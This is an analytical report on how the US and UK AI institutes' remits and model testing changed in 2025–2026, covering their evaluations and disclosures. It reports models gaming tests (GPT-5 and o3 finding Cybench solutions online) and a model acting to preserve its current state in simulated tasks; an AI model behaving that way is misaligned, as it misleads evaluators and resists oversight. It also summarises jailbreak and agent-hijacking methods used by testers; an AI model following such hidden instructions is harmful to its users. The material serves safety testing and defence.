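CAISI is to work with the rest of NIST on ways to measure and improve the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. Lutnick's version covers only security. The 2024 memorandum had ordered guidance for developers on a wider range of subjects, including societal risks such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people.

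Of the duties Lutnick gave CAISI, the most important for testing is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. These are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The memorandum had listed the same three risks first, in the same order, but it also included several items that Lutnick's list omits. It named "system autonomy", meaning a model's capacity to act on its own, and asked for tests of whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other dangerous models. It also asked the institute to consider, where appropriate, risks to privacy, civil rights and freedom of expression.

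The words "such as" allow CAISI to test for other things. "Demonstrable" is more restrictive, though Lutnick did not define it. Testers can demonstrate that a model breaks into a simulated network, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a model would deceive its developer once it was capable enough to get away with it. A strict manager could cite "demonstrable" to turn down work on that kind of deception.

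Lutnick's June statement also sets no target for testing and does not specify that it should happen before release. The memorandum had directed the institute to arrange testing both before and after public release, and to try, within 180 days, to test at least two frontier models before their release. The agreements of August 2024 still provided for early access, but CAISI could have carried out every duty listed in the statement by testing only models already on the market.

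**Foreign capabilities.** CAISI is to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track how widely people adopt foreign systems, and assess the state of international competition. The memorandum had not assigned the institute this work. The work needs no cooperation from American developers, and much of it is closer to market analysis than to safety testing.

CAISI was also instructed to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior". This is technically similar to alignment evaluation, since in both cases testers look for behavior that a model hides. But the instruction applied only to adversaries' systems. An American model might also behave covertly as an unintended result of its training, and CAISI had no explicit instructions to check for that.

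The statement lists a duty to work with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. Most of these already belonged to the TRAINS taskforce or had helped test o1, so the duty mainly confirmed an existing arrangement.

**Resistance to foreign regulation.** The last duty is to represent American interests abroad, oppose foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome, and secure American dominance of international AI standards. Biden's memorandum had instead made a "stable and responsible framework" for international AI governance a goal for the whole government. Lutnick did not mention the joint tests with Britain or any other allied institute. A body may find it hard to test models with a foreign government while lobbying against that government's rules.

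### The AI Action Plan

The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January, came out on 23 July and gives CAISI a part in more than a dozen recommended actions. One of them says that CAISI should lead evaluations of frontier systems for national-security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from agencies that know about cyberattack and weapons. This repeats the central testing duty in firmer terms than Lutnick had used. The weapons now include nuclear, radiological and explosive ones as well as chemical and biological. The 2024 memorandum had left the assessment of nuclear risk to the Department of Energy.

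The plan says American models should be tested because they are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess" before long. This is a good reason to test early and thoroughly, and an administration hostile to regulation could accept it. But it has little to do with protecting American users from American products, and the plan lists the evaluations under international diplomacy and security.

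Several of the other tasks concerned China and other adversaries. CAISI was to help gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects. It was also to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish the results "as appropriate". This brought testing for political bias back into the institute's work, but only for Chinese models. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general guide to managing AI risks.

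The plan also restored part of what the June statement had left out. It acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It therefore recommended a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against hostile inputs. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, would lead the programme in collaboration with CAISI. CAISI would also help run a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, "use control" and security flaws, among other things. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, welcomed these passages and CAISI's role in setting standards.

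The plan gave CAISI's staff an official reason, which they had lacked in June, to study how models behave when nobody is misusing them. Its stated motive, however, is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work "where lives are at stake". Research on control is also different from testing a company's next model for signs of sabotage.

Other tasks included helping companies protect their models from thieves and insiders, writing standards for high-security data centres, advising agencies on how to run their own evaluations, and holding meetings at least twice a year for people who build tests. The plan recommends recruiting leading researchers for CAISI and other agencies. CAISI would need them, because the list is long for a small office, and work on Chinese models or data centres could easily take staff time away from testing the next American release.

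### The two remits before and after

The American columns below compare the 2024 memorandum with the June 2025 statement and the July plan. The British columns compare the launch announcement and the Bletchley statement with Kyle's announcement, letter and statement to Parliament.

| | US, 2024 | US, June–July 2025 | UK, 2023 | UK, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to test | Before and after release | Not specified | Before and after release | Not specified |
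| Misuse | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | The same, plus nuclear, radiological and explosive weapons in July | Misuse in general | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, fraud, child sexual abuse |
| Models acting on their own | "System autonomy" | Absent in June; research on control in July | Loss of human control | Absent on 14 February; present on 24 February |
| Bias and civil rights | Where appropriate | Absent, except for political slant in Chinese models | Included | Ruled out |
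| Foreign models | No separate task | Backdoors, foreign influence, state of competition | Mainly the job of the country of origin | Any model, open or closed |
| Dealings abroad | Government-wide aim of responsible international governance | Oppose burdensome foreign rules; dominate standards | Share results when safe | Share research with allies |

Although Kyle said nothing would change, he removed part of the original remit. Lutnick kept the main testing duty almost word for word, despite announcing a new beginning. On paper, the American remit narrowed more because it lost autonomy as well as civil rights, and the July plan restored only some of that. Both governments stopped specifying that tests should happen before release. This probably mattered little in Britain, because Kyle had promised that the work would continue. In the United States, where the administration was new and the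 institute had no director, it made pre-release testing more dependent on the goodwill of the companies and the institute's staff.

### Three readings of the change

In MacKenzie's press release *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He took the American institute's interest in security flaws and model evaluation as a sign that the administration understood that innovation and security go together. He had been more guarded about the British institute in February, when he expressed a hope that its work would continue: "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on" (MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*).

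Carson had a reason to stress continuity. His group had campaigned against the cuts in February and had little to gain by telling a sceptical administration that it had just abolished something. But the texts support his central point, since the duty to make voluntary agreements and evaluate models survived in both countries. If he was right, the same companies should have kept submitting their strongest models before release, and testers should have looked for roughly the same things as in 2024. The institutes should also have kept publishing reports with scores and comparison models, as they did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Carson added that Congress still had to give CAISI enough resources and authority, so a decline caused by lack of money would not prove him wrong.

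In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (2025), Carvão and two Harvard students, Yashiro and Jeloka, see the new name as a change of priorities. They associate the old institute with a vision of long-term risk reduction and public accountability, and CAISI with a competing vision of "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". They argue that security work is well documented and measurable but may be too narrow, whereas "safety" implies a broader commitment to minimise harm and guard against catastrophe.

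Some of their evidence is stronger than the rest. Lutnick's attack on regulation is on the record, and so is the disappearance of autonomy from the list of risks, though they do not discuss it. They also cite OpenAI's March proposal to turn the institute into a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the federal government, which they sum up as "speed over scrutiny". That summary seems too hasty, because a company that deals with only one office may well submit more models, and the office can still test them as thoroughly as it chooses. They analysed 10,068 public comments on the action plan and found that close to 94% of civil society respondents emphasised the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of Big Tech submissions favoured acceleration. These figures show whom the administration was likely to disappoint, but not what CAISI's testers would do.

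If this reading is right, there could still be plenty of testing, but it would concentrate on hacking and weapons, which are easy to measure, and give little attention to long-term questions such as whether a model deceives its developers. There would also be less openness, because the three authors think public accountability was part of what was lost. A detailed CAISI report on deception or sabotage by an American model would count heavily against their reading. It fits Britain less well, since Kyle had explicitly kept the risks that come from models themselves in scope.

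Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, responded to the British announcement. She took the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. She argued that such systems have flaws of their own, since attackers can exploit them and extract sensitive training data. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would give them "a clean chit before they are ready", and wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry. The government had published its memorandum with Anthropic on the same day as the announcement.

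The British documents only weakly support this reading. Kyle described Dstl's role as assessing scientific capabilities that might be dangerous, and weapons scientists are the obvious people to judge whether a chatbot's advice on nerve agents would work. This test for misuse would be needed even if the armed forces never bought a model.

Khlaaf's reading fits the later American plan better. The 2024 memorandum expressly excluded the institute from evaluating AI for the government's own national-security use and left that to the agencies concerned. The 2025 plan gave CAISI a consulting role on an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies and a part in guidelines for federal agencies' own evaluations. It also gave defence needs as one reason for research on control.

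If the institutes' purpose was shifting to defence use, we would expect them to have started testing whether models are reliable and secure enough for officials and soldiers, as well as whether criminals can misuse them. We would also expect more of the work to have become classified, and agencies to have started treating favourable results as approval for government purchases. Secrecy alone would not be enough to show this shift, because an institute that tests only for weapons risks also has good reason to keep its results private. What the institutes tested for, and whether an agency relied on the results when it decided to buy, would be better evidence.

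## Mid-2025 to early 2026: which models still went to government testers

OpenAI and Anthropic kept submitting models to both governments after the two institutes changed their names, but the testing left much less of a public record than in 2024. The institutes had published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but they published no more between May 2025 and March 2026. Readers have to piece together what the institutes tested from system cards, accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025 and, in Google's case, a spokesperson's answers to journalists.

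| Model | Release | US institute, before release | UK institute, before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | – | No; received the model after release |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | Weapons, hacking, autonomy, safeguards | Weapons, hacking, autonomy, safeguards |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | July 2025 | Early access; main test after release | Safeguards against biological misuse |
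| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | No safety report at launch | No safety report at launch |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | August 2025 | Safeguards only | Safeguards only |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | – | Safeguards against biological misuse |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | – | Alignment |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | – | Alignment |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | Biological weapons | – |

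The institute may still have tested a model marked with a dash, and a model missing from the table may also have gone through government tests. For example, OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that the US institute had been evaluating the company's models for their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology for more than a year, but didn't name the models.

### What the system cards disclose

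Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 has 124 pages, with two short paragraphs on government testing near the end. It confirms that the US and UK institutes both tested Opus 4 before release for catastrophic risks related to hacking, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic gave no scores, dates or terms of access, and mentioned no government test of Sonnet 4.

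The results would have been useful because Anthropic was unsure how dangerous Opus 4 was. The company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, so it released the model with stronger protections as a precaution. Two governments with access to weapons specialists had just examined the same model, but the card doesn't show whether they shared the company's doubts. Anthropic did promise the institutes a "minimally redacted" copy of its internal report on the model's capabilities.

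A few weeks after the autonomy test, Lutnick gave the American institute a list of risks that did not include autonomy.

When Anthropic upgraded Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 in August, it skipped the governments' capability tests. According to its *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the company "did not conduct new pre-deployment evaluations with external government partners" because Opus 4.1 was only an incremental improvement. Anthropic's own tests support that description. For example, Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, and Opus 4 solved 16. But the next month Anthropic listed Opus 4.1 among the models whose safeguards both institutes had tested "prior to deployment". The two statements can both be true if the institutes attacked the filters around Opus 4.1 without measuring the model's capabilities again.

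In September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also fell below the level at which Anthropic's safety policy requires a comprehensive assessment. That level is a model "notably more capable" than its predecessors, meaning roughly a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic still gave the UK institute an early version, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model quotes the institute's findings at some length. In simulated tasks, the early version acted to preserve its current state 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. The testers warned that these figures only compare models, and that the absolute rates would not carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic had disclosed far less about the government tests of Opus 4.

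The UK institute later tested Opus 4.5 for sabotage and published that work itself. The system card for Opus 4.6 has a section on biological tests that Anthropic carried out with CAISI, the US institute. The tests concerned Anthropic's next danger threshold, at which a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. So CAISI was still testing a leading American model for one of its core risks in early 2026, eight months after Lutnick's announcement.

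Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. It suggests that the two institutes started testing for different things. The confirmed American tests concern weapons, hacking and product security, while the confirmed British tests include alignment from autumn 2025 onwards. But the evidence covers few models, and a single undisclosed American alignment test would contradict this pattern.

### What the companies got out of it

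On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. These accounts are the best evidence of why a company would volunteer for testing that no law requires. They deal almost entirely with safeguards and product security, so they don't show how capable the models were, which the 2024 reports had tried to assess.

OpenAI gave US testers at CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and browses the web for its user. CAISI staff used that access to learn how the system was built, then began attacking it in earnest once it was on sale. They found the two flaws CyberScoop reported on and combined them with a hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions in material the agent reads divert it from its task. The full attack worked about half the time.

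CAISI's testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI says CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but CyberScoop attributed that mistake to OpenAI's engineers. Someone with less time or interest would probably have dismissed them as harmless. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them.

The UK institute worked with OpenAI for longer and in more depth. In May 2025, it began attacking the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons, and it continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests.

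OpenAI gave the government testers access that no customer gets, including prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with certain protections removed, and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning of the AI monitors that screen for dangerous conversations, and could ask OpenAI to switch off particular defences to test the others separately. OpenAI also disabled the system that would have banned their accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built configurations for the testers in response to what they found.

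The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by fixing its policy enforcement, and to others by retraining its filters. One group of flaws let harmful material pass in or out unchecked. The institute found these only because it tested the whole product as well as the model. OpenAI did not date the individual repairs. Since the work began two months before the first launch and went through repeated rounds of attack and repair, some repairs very likely reached users on the day of release.

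According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards became substantially stronger over these months. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, so a real attacker would probably have had their account banned before finishing. In 2024, the institute had needed only an old jailbreak, unchanged, to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with nearly every harmful request within five attempts. These are different companies' products, and OpenAI published no success rates, but the evidence strongly suggests some improvement.

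Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block attempts to jailbreak a model. Both institutes attacked several versions of the classifiers, some before release and some after. They found ways to disguise harmful requests, to split them into harmless-looking pieces and to make it seem that a person had already checked the material. They also built a program that strengthened weak jailbreaks by trying variations.

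Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually. One of the universal jailbreaks exposed a more general fault, and the company redesigned its safeguard architecture in response. Anthropic had given the institutes models at every level of protection, from none to full, so that they could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones. It had also shared design documents, a list of known weaknesses and the live scores its filters gave each message. The scores let the testers see at once whether a new version of an attack was closer to succeeding. At critical stages the teams were in touch daily.

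Such access helps testers find more flaws but makes the tests less realistic. OpenAI acknowledged that an attacker without the same help would have had great difficulty finding some of the failures the British team found. Companies benefit because they learn of weaknesses before anyone can exploit them, but outsiders can't infer much from the number of flaws about how exposed the public is.

Both companies chose what to disclose. Anthropic did not say which institute found what or how many flaws remained unfixed, and describing an unfixed flaw would have been unwise. But both institutes knew the facts and publicly endorsed the accounts, so the companies are unlikely to have invented or greatly exaggerated anything.

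The institutes' own statements are much shorter and emphasize different purposes. AISI said the work would help developers strengthen their systems and give governments a better understanding of AI's risks. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) concentrates on protecting American companies and their innovations from threats such as "malicious cyber actors". The testers may have done much the same work in either case, but an institute that sees itself mainly as a service to the companies has less reason to publish a result that embarrasses one of them.

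NIST also credited the UK institute as a partner and promised that the two would keep working together. Lutnick's June statement had not mentioned joint testing with Britain, so NIST's promise is evidence that the joint testing continued.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

If Politico's reporting was right, London-based Google DeepMind was the only major company to give the UK institute a model before release in 2024. In 2025, members of Britain's parliaments accused it of breaking a promise.

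Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and advertised it as far ahead of its rivals. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had published no safety assessment. Google published a short model card 22 days after the release and expanded it to 17 pages on 28 April, adding details of particular tests. By then, according to TIME, Google had concluded that the model showed "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google mentioned external testers but did not name them, and would not tell journalists whether any government had been involved.

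This silence mattered because Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose how outsiders, "such as governments", took part in assessing them.

On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Sixty parliamentarians from Westminster and the devolved legislatures signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) calls the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to commit to a timetable for safety reports, and to name the government bodies that test each model and give the dates of the tests.

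Google denied breaking any commitment. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), a company spokesperson said that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone them too. Google told TIME the same, but added that it had shared the model with the UK institute only after the March release, which the lawmakers had not known when they wrote.

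How bad this was depends on what counts as a release. Google had already given the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, because it wanted to get it to them "asap". In April, a senior Google manager, Tulsee Doshi, had described the model as "experimental" and said that a model card would come with the full production launch. On that view, a test in April or May could still be a test before deployment. The signatories were right to reject the label, because if the model could have helped someone to commit a crime, it could have done so from the day users got it.

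Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments is less clear. They called for outside evaluators "as appropriate", which lets a company decide that a government test before release was not appropriate. The charge is stronger on disclosure, because Google had promised to explain how governments were involved and for five months did not, even when reporters asked. It then gave the answer to a magazine rather than in a safety report.

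Britain could do little about the late test. The institute had no power to insist on seeing the model in March, and outsiders learned that it hadn't seen it then only because Google chose to tell TIME. Peter Kyle had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025, TIME noted, the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration. One late test does not show that Google had stopped working with the institute, and the dispute is not evidence about Google's later models.

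Other companies had also published little. xAI had not yet released a safety report for Grok 4, its July model, when the letter came out. OpenAI had published one for Deep Research 22 days after launching the tool in February, and had declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Nolan observed that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one.

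These omissions don't prove that the models went untested, but they show how much the system depended on definitions set by the companies rather than the institutes. Google decided when a model counted as released, OpenAI decided what counted as a frontier model, and Anthropic decided which upgrade was too small to need a new government test. Each of these judgements was defensible to some degree.

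### Chinese models, tested in public

The detailed results that the US institute published in this period were about Chinese models. The first report, on the developer DeepSeek, came out on 30 September 2025. Trump had called for research on Chinese frontier models in his action plan. The institute didn't need permission to test DeepSeek's models because the company publishes their weights, the files needed to run them. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the testers downloaded the weights and ran the models themselves instead of using DeepSeek's service.

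They compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). They used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others private sets that the institute had built with universities and other federal agencies.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the performance gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow hidden malicious instructions as agents built on the American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login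 details.

The testers also measured things that had little to do with safety. They found that one American model, GPT-5-mini according to the security news site iHLS, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. That figure covers only one model, so it doesn't show that American models in general were cheaper. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

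Lutnick introduced the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that "American AI dominates". Eric Hartford, who builds and openly distributes models without the usual refusals, thought these remarks revealed the report's purpose. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called it a "political hit piece" meant to protect American companies from free competition. His work gave him an interest in the matter, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

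He complained that outsiders could not reproduce results from the institute's private benchmarks. This is true, but keeping the questions private also means a model cannot have seen the answers during training. Much of the evaluation, however, used public benchmarks, and anyone can download DeepSeek's models and check those scores.

Hartford also argued that the report blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running its models on one's own computer, which does not. NIST's announcement does move quickly from the models' weaknesses to the dangers of relying on foreign AI. He pointed out that the institute had found no backdoor or spyware in the models, and NIST's summary of its findings lists none. Lutnick had ordered the institute in June to look for these, so it would have been informative to say whether it had looked and what it found.

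Hartford's best objection is that the institute did not test older American models for jailbreaks, and he suspected that they would have done badly too. The institute's own 2024 report supports this, because jailbreaks, most of them public, had worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least half the time. The requests and methods were different, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a leading American model had the same weakness less than a year before the institute found it in DeepSeek's models. The finding suggests that DeepSeek had put less into safeguards, but it is poor evidence that Chinese models are dangerous because they are Chinese.

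But he was wrong that the institute left out other open models. It tested OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is open, and published the scores again in December in a second evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
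| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

Lutnick's claim of dominance fits only some of the results. The American lead was large in hacking, where GPT-5 solved 84% more of the Cybench tasks than V3.1 did, so "over 20%" was a cautious summary. The lead in general knowledge was very small, and among the open models, V3.1 comfortably beat gpt-oss at software and mathematics. Kimi narrowly beat every American model on the mathematics test shown here, but on a second one GPT-5 scored 91.9% and Kimi 84.3%.

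The institute published numbers that contradicted its own minister, which is the strongest answer to the charge of bias. According to MeriTalk, the testers also sensibly cautioned in the DeepSeek report that their measurements had "methodological limitations" and that including a model did not mean endorsing it. When NIST evaluated DeepSeek's V4 model in 2026, it first reproduced one of the developer's own scores to make sure that its test set-up was not limiting the model's performance.

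The institute appears to have measured honestly, but the administration chose the subject and several of the questions with competition with China in mind. A trade ministry would want to know about a competitor's price, popularity and agreement with the Communist Party. The institute also measured Kimi's popularity and found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The institute ran no comparable test for American political slant.

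### The silence about American models

The two evaluations of Chinese models also contain some of the most detailed figures the US government published about American models in this period. In these evaluations, the institute tested GPT-5 and Opus 4 only for comparison, alongside models already on the market. The published comparison does not cover biological or chemical weapons, the risks for which the institute had examined Opus 4 before release.

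The US institute published some of its findings. The post *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by institute researchers Hamin and Edelman, discusses models that reach the right answer in a test by improper means. NIST's accompanying chart shows three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge by finding the solution online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. It shows none for the other models, including several from Anthropic and China. In an early 2026 post on agent hijacking, NIST compared DeepSeek's models unfavourably with leading American ones. Both posts are useful to people who build tests, but neither would help someone decide whether a new American model was safe to release.

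The institute had obvious reasons to treat DeepSeek differently from OpenAI and Anthropic. It had no agreement with DeepSeek that might require confidentiality, and it did not depend on DeepSeek's goodwill for access to the next model. OpenAI and Anthropic could withdraw at any time, so the institute might lose early access to their models if it published an unflattering report. Some results about weapons would be too dangerous to publish in any case.

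But the two institutes had faced the same difficulties in 2024, and had published their scores while leaving out anything that might help an attacker. Anthropic continued to work with both institutes afterwards. The US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the public had seen the results of very few.

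## 2025 to early 2026: what the UK institute tested for

The UK institute published much more about its own work than the US institute did, so outsiders can check what changed after "security" replaced "safety" in its name. In February 2025, critics saw the government "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. If they were right, the institute's work on anything other than hacking, weapons and crime should have shrunk over the following year.

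Less than three months after it was renamed, the AI Security Institute published its priorities in *Our Research Agenda*. The agenda lists six areas of risk: hacking, science that could also be used to make weapons, crime, AI systems that act on their own, "human influence", and "societal resilience". Societal resilience, which concerns the effects of AI as it spreads through the economy and public life, was a new activity for 2025. The agenda also covers safeguards and alignment, which it treats as solutions rather than risks.

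The institute's plans for work on hacking, crime, autonomy and safeguards describe testing models before release. Its plans for work on human influence and societal resilience describe surveys, experiments on volunteers and tracking how people use AI, but don't mention pre-release tests. So the institute's research could broaden while its pre-release tests stayed much the same.

| Risk | Published work before February 2025 | Work by early 2026 | Change |
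|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Short challenges, 47 in the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 80 automated tests, plus simulated networks | Grew |
| Crime | No separate team | A team working with the Home Office | Began |
| Chemistry and biology | Question sets and written laboratory tasks | Laboratory trials, advice from photographs, DNA design | Grew |
| Safeguards | Jailbreaks of single models | Months-long attacks on companies' full defences | Grew |
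| Autonomy and self-replication | Software and reasoning tasks | A dedicated self-replication benchmark | Grew |
| Deception and sabotage by the model | No alignment evaluation in the joint reports | Tests for sabotage and deliberate underperformance | Began |
| Persuasion | Little | Large experiments on political opinion | Grew |
| Emotional reliance | A survey on human-like chatbots | Surveys and randomised trials | Grew |
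| Bias and free expression | Bias in the remit, but no published test | Outside the remit | Stopped on paper |

The institute's work on "safety cases", structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting, became less visible. It had a series of posts on them in 2024 and published the last post under that label four days before the renaming. The work continued, though. The agenda describes safety cases as something that all the institute's teams work on, and the institute published an example for safeguards in May 2025.

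### The Frontier AI Trends Report

Until the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute had shared most of its results only within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025, it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of how the leading models had changed over two years of testing.

The report focuses on models released between 2022 and October 2025. The testers normally ran each task ten times per model and averaged the results. Most of the charts plot the highest score any model had reached by a given date, to show how fast the most capable models are improving.

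It is much less useful for judging a particular release, because UK AISI did not name the models or their developers. A reader can't tell which results came from pre-deployment tests, or whether one company's models were more dangerous than another's. The two joint reports of 2024 allowed that kind of comparison.

The testers thought they might be underestimating what the models could do, because they often couldn't retrain a model for the task and gave models less computing power than they could have used. For some models released before 2025, they tested a later version but plotted it at the original release date, which can make progress look slower than it was.

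Newer work had already overtaken several of the figures by the middle of 2026.

| Measure | Early result | Result in the Trends Report | Newer result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of hacking task a model can finish half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025; doubling about every eight months | Doubling every few months, and speeding up |
| Simulated attack on a network | – | Low success beyond the easiest early stage | Two models had finished a whole attack by spring 2026 |
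| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 | – |
| Self-replication tasks | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 | – |
| Biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% below, 2022 | 60% above, 2025 | – |
| Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later | An automated method, February 2026 |
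| Lag of open models behind closed ones | – | Four to eight months in general ability | Four to seven months in hacking |

### Hacking, crime and weapons

Hacking was already a main subject in 2024, and the institute's work on it grew the most visibly. In addition to automated tests, the AI Security Institute developed a method it calls expert probing, in which security and AI specialists work together with a model to find the least human help it needs to finish a task. This matches how a skilled attacker would use a model more closely than tests in which the model works alone.

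The testers also found that two weeks of improving the tools and instructions they gave one leading model raised its score on a set of practice tasks by nearly ten percentage points. With these improvements, the model needed only about 13% as much text processing to solve a quarter of the tasks as it did without them. A tester with three days before a launch would probably miss much of that ability.

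Short challenges can't show whether a model could carry out an attack from beginning to end, so the institute added cyber ranges. The Trends Report describes one in which the model had to find nine flags, each of which required several steps. The published results cover the first three. Models increasingly found the easiest of these, but seldom the other two. But by the time the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, models had begun to complete one of its simulated attacks unaided.

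The work on crime was new. The institute and other parts of government wrote a set of questions asking for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. Staff reworded the questions many times and put them to various models, and another model graded each answer as substantial, insubstantial or a refusal. The institute admitted that this measured only whether a model would comply with a single written request, not whether the answer would help a criminal. In early 2026 it partly addressed this problem with a method for measuring how much a model could assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

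The institute is most secretive about its chemistry and biology testing. It left the details out of its May agenda and withheld the most dangerous tasks from the Trends Report. Even so, it published more on biology than it had in 2024, when the joint reports gave biology scores only from the US institute.

The British testers wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on biology and 48% on chemistry. A model that scores 60% higher than the biology experts therefore gets about 61%, which is still well short of full marks.

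UK AISI tested whether models could help someone in a laboratory, as well as whether they could answer questions. It asked people without a scientific background to write step-by-step laboratory instructions (a protocol) for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group that had only the internet. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the group with a model would have.

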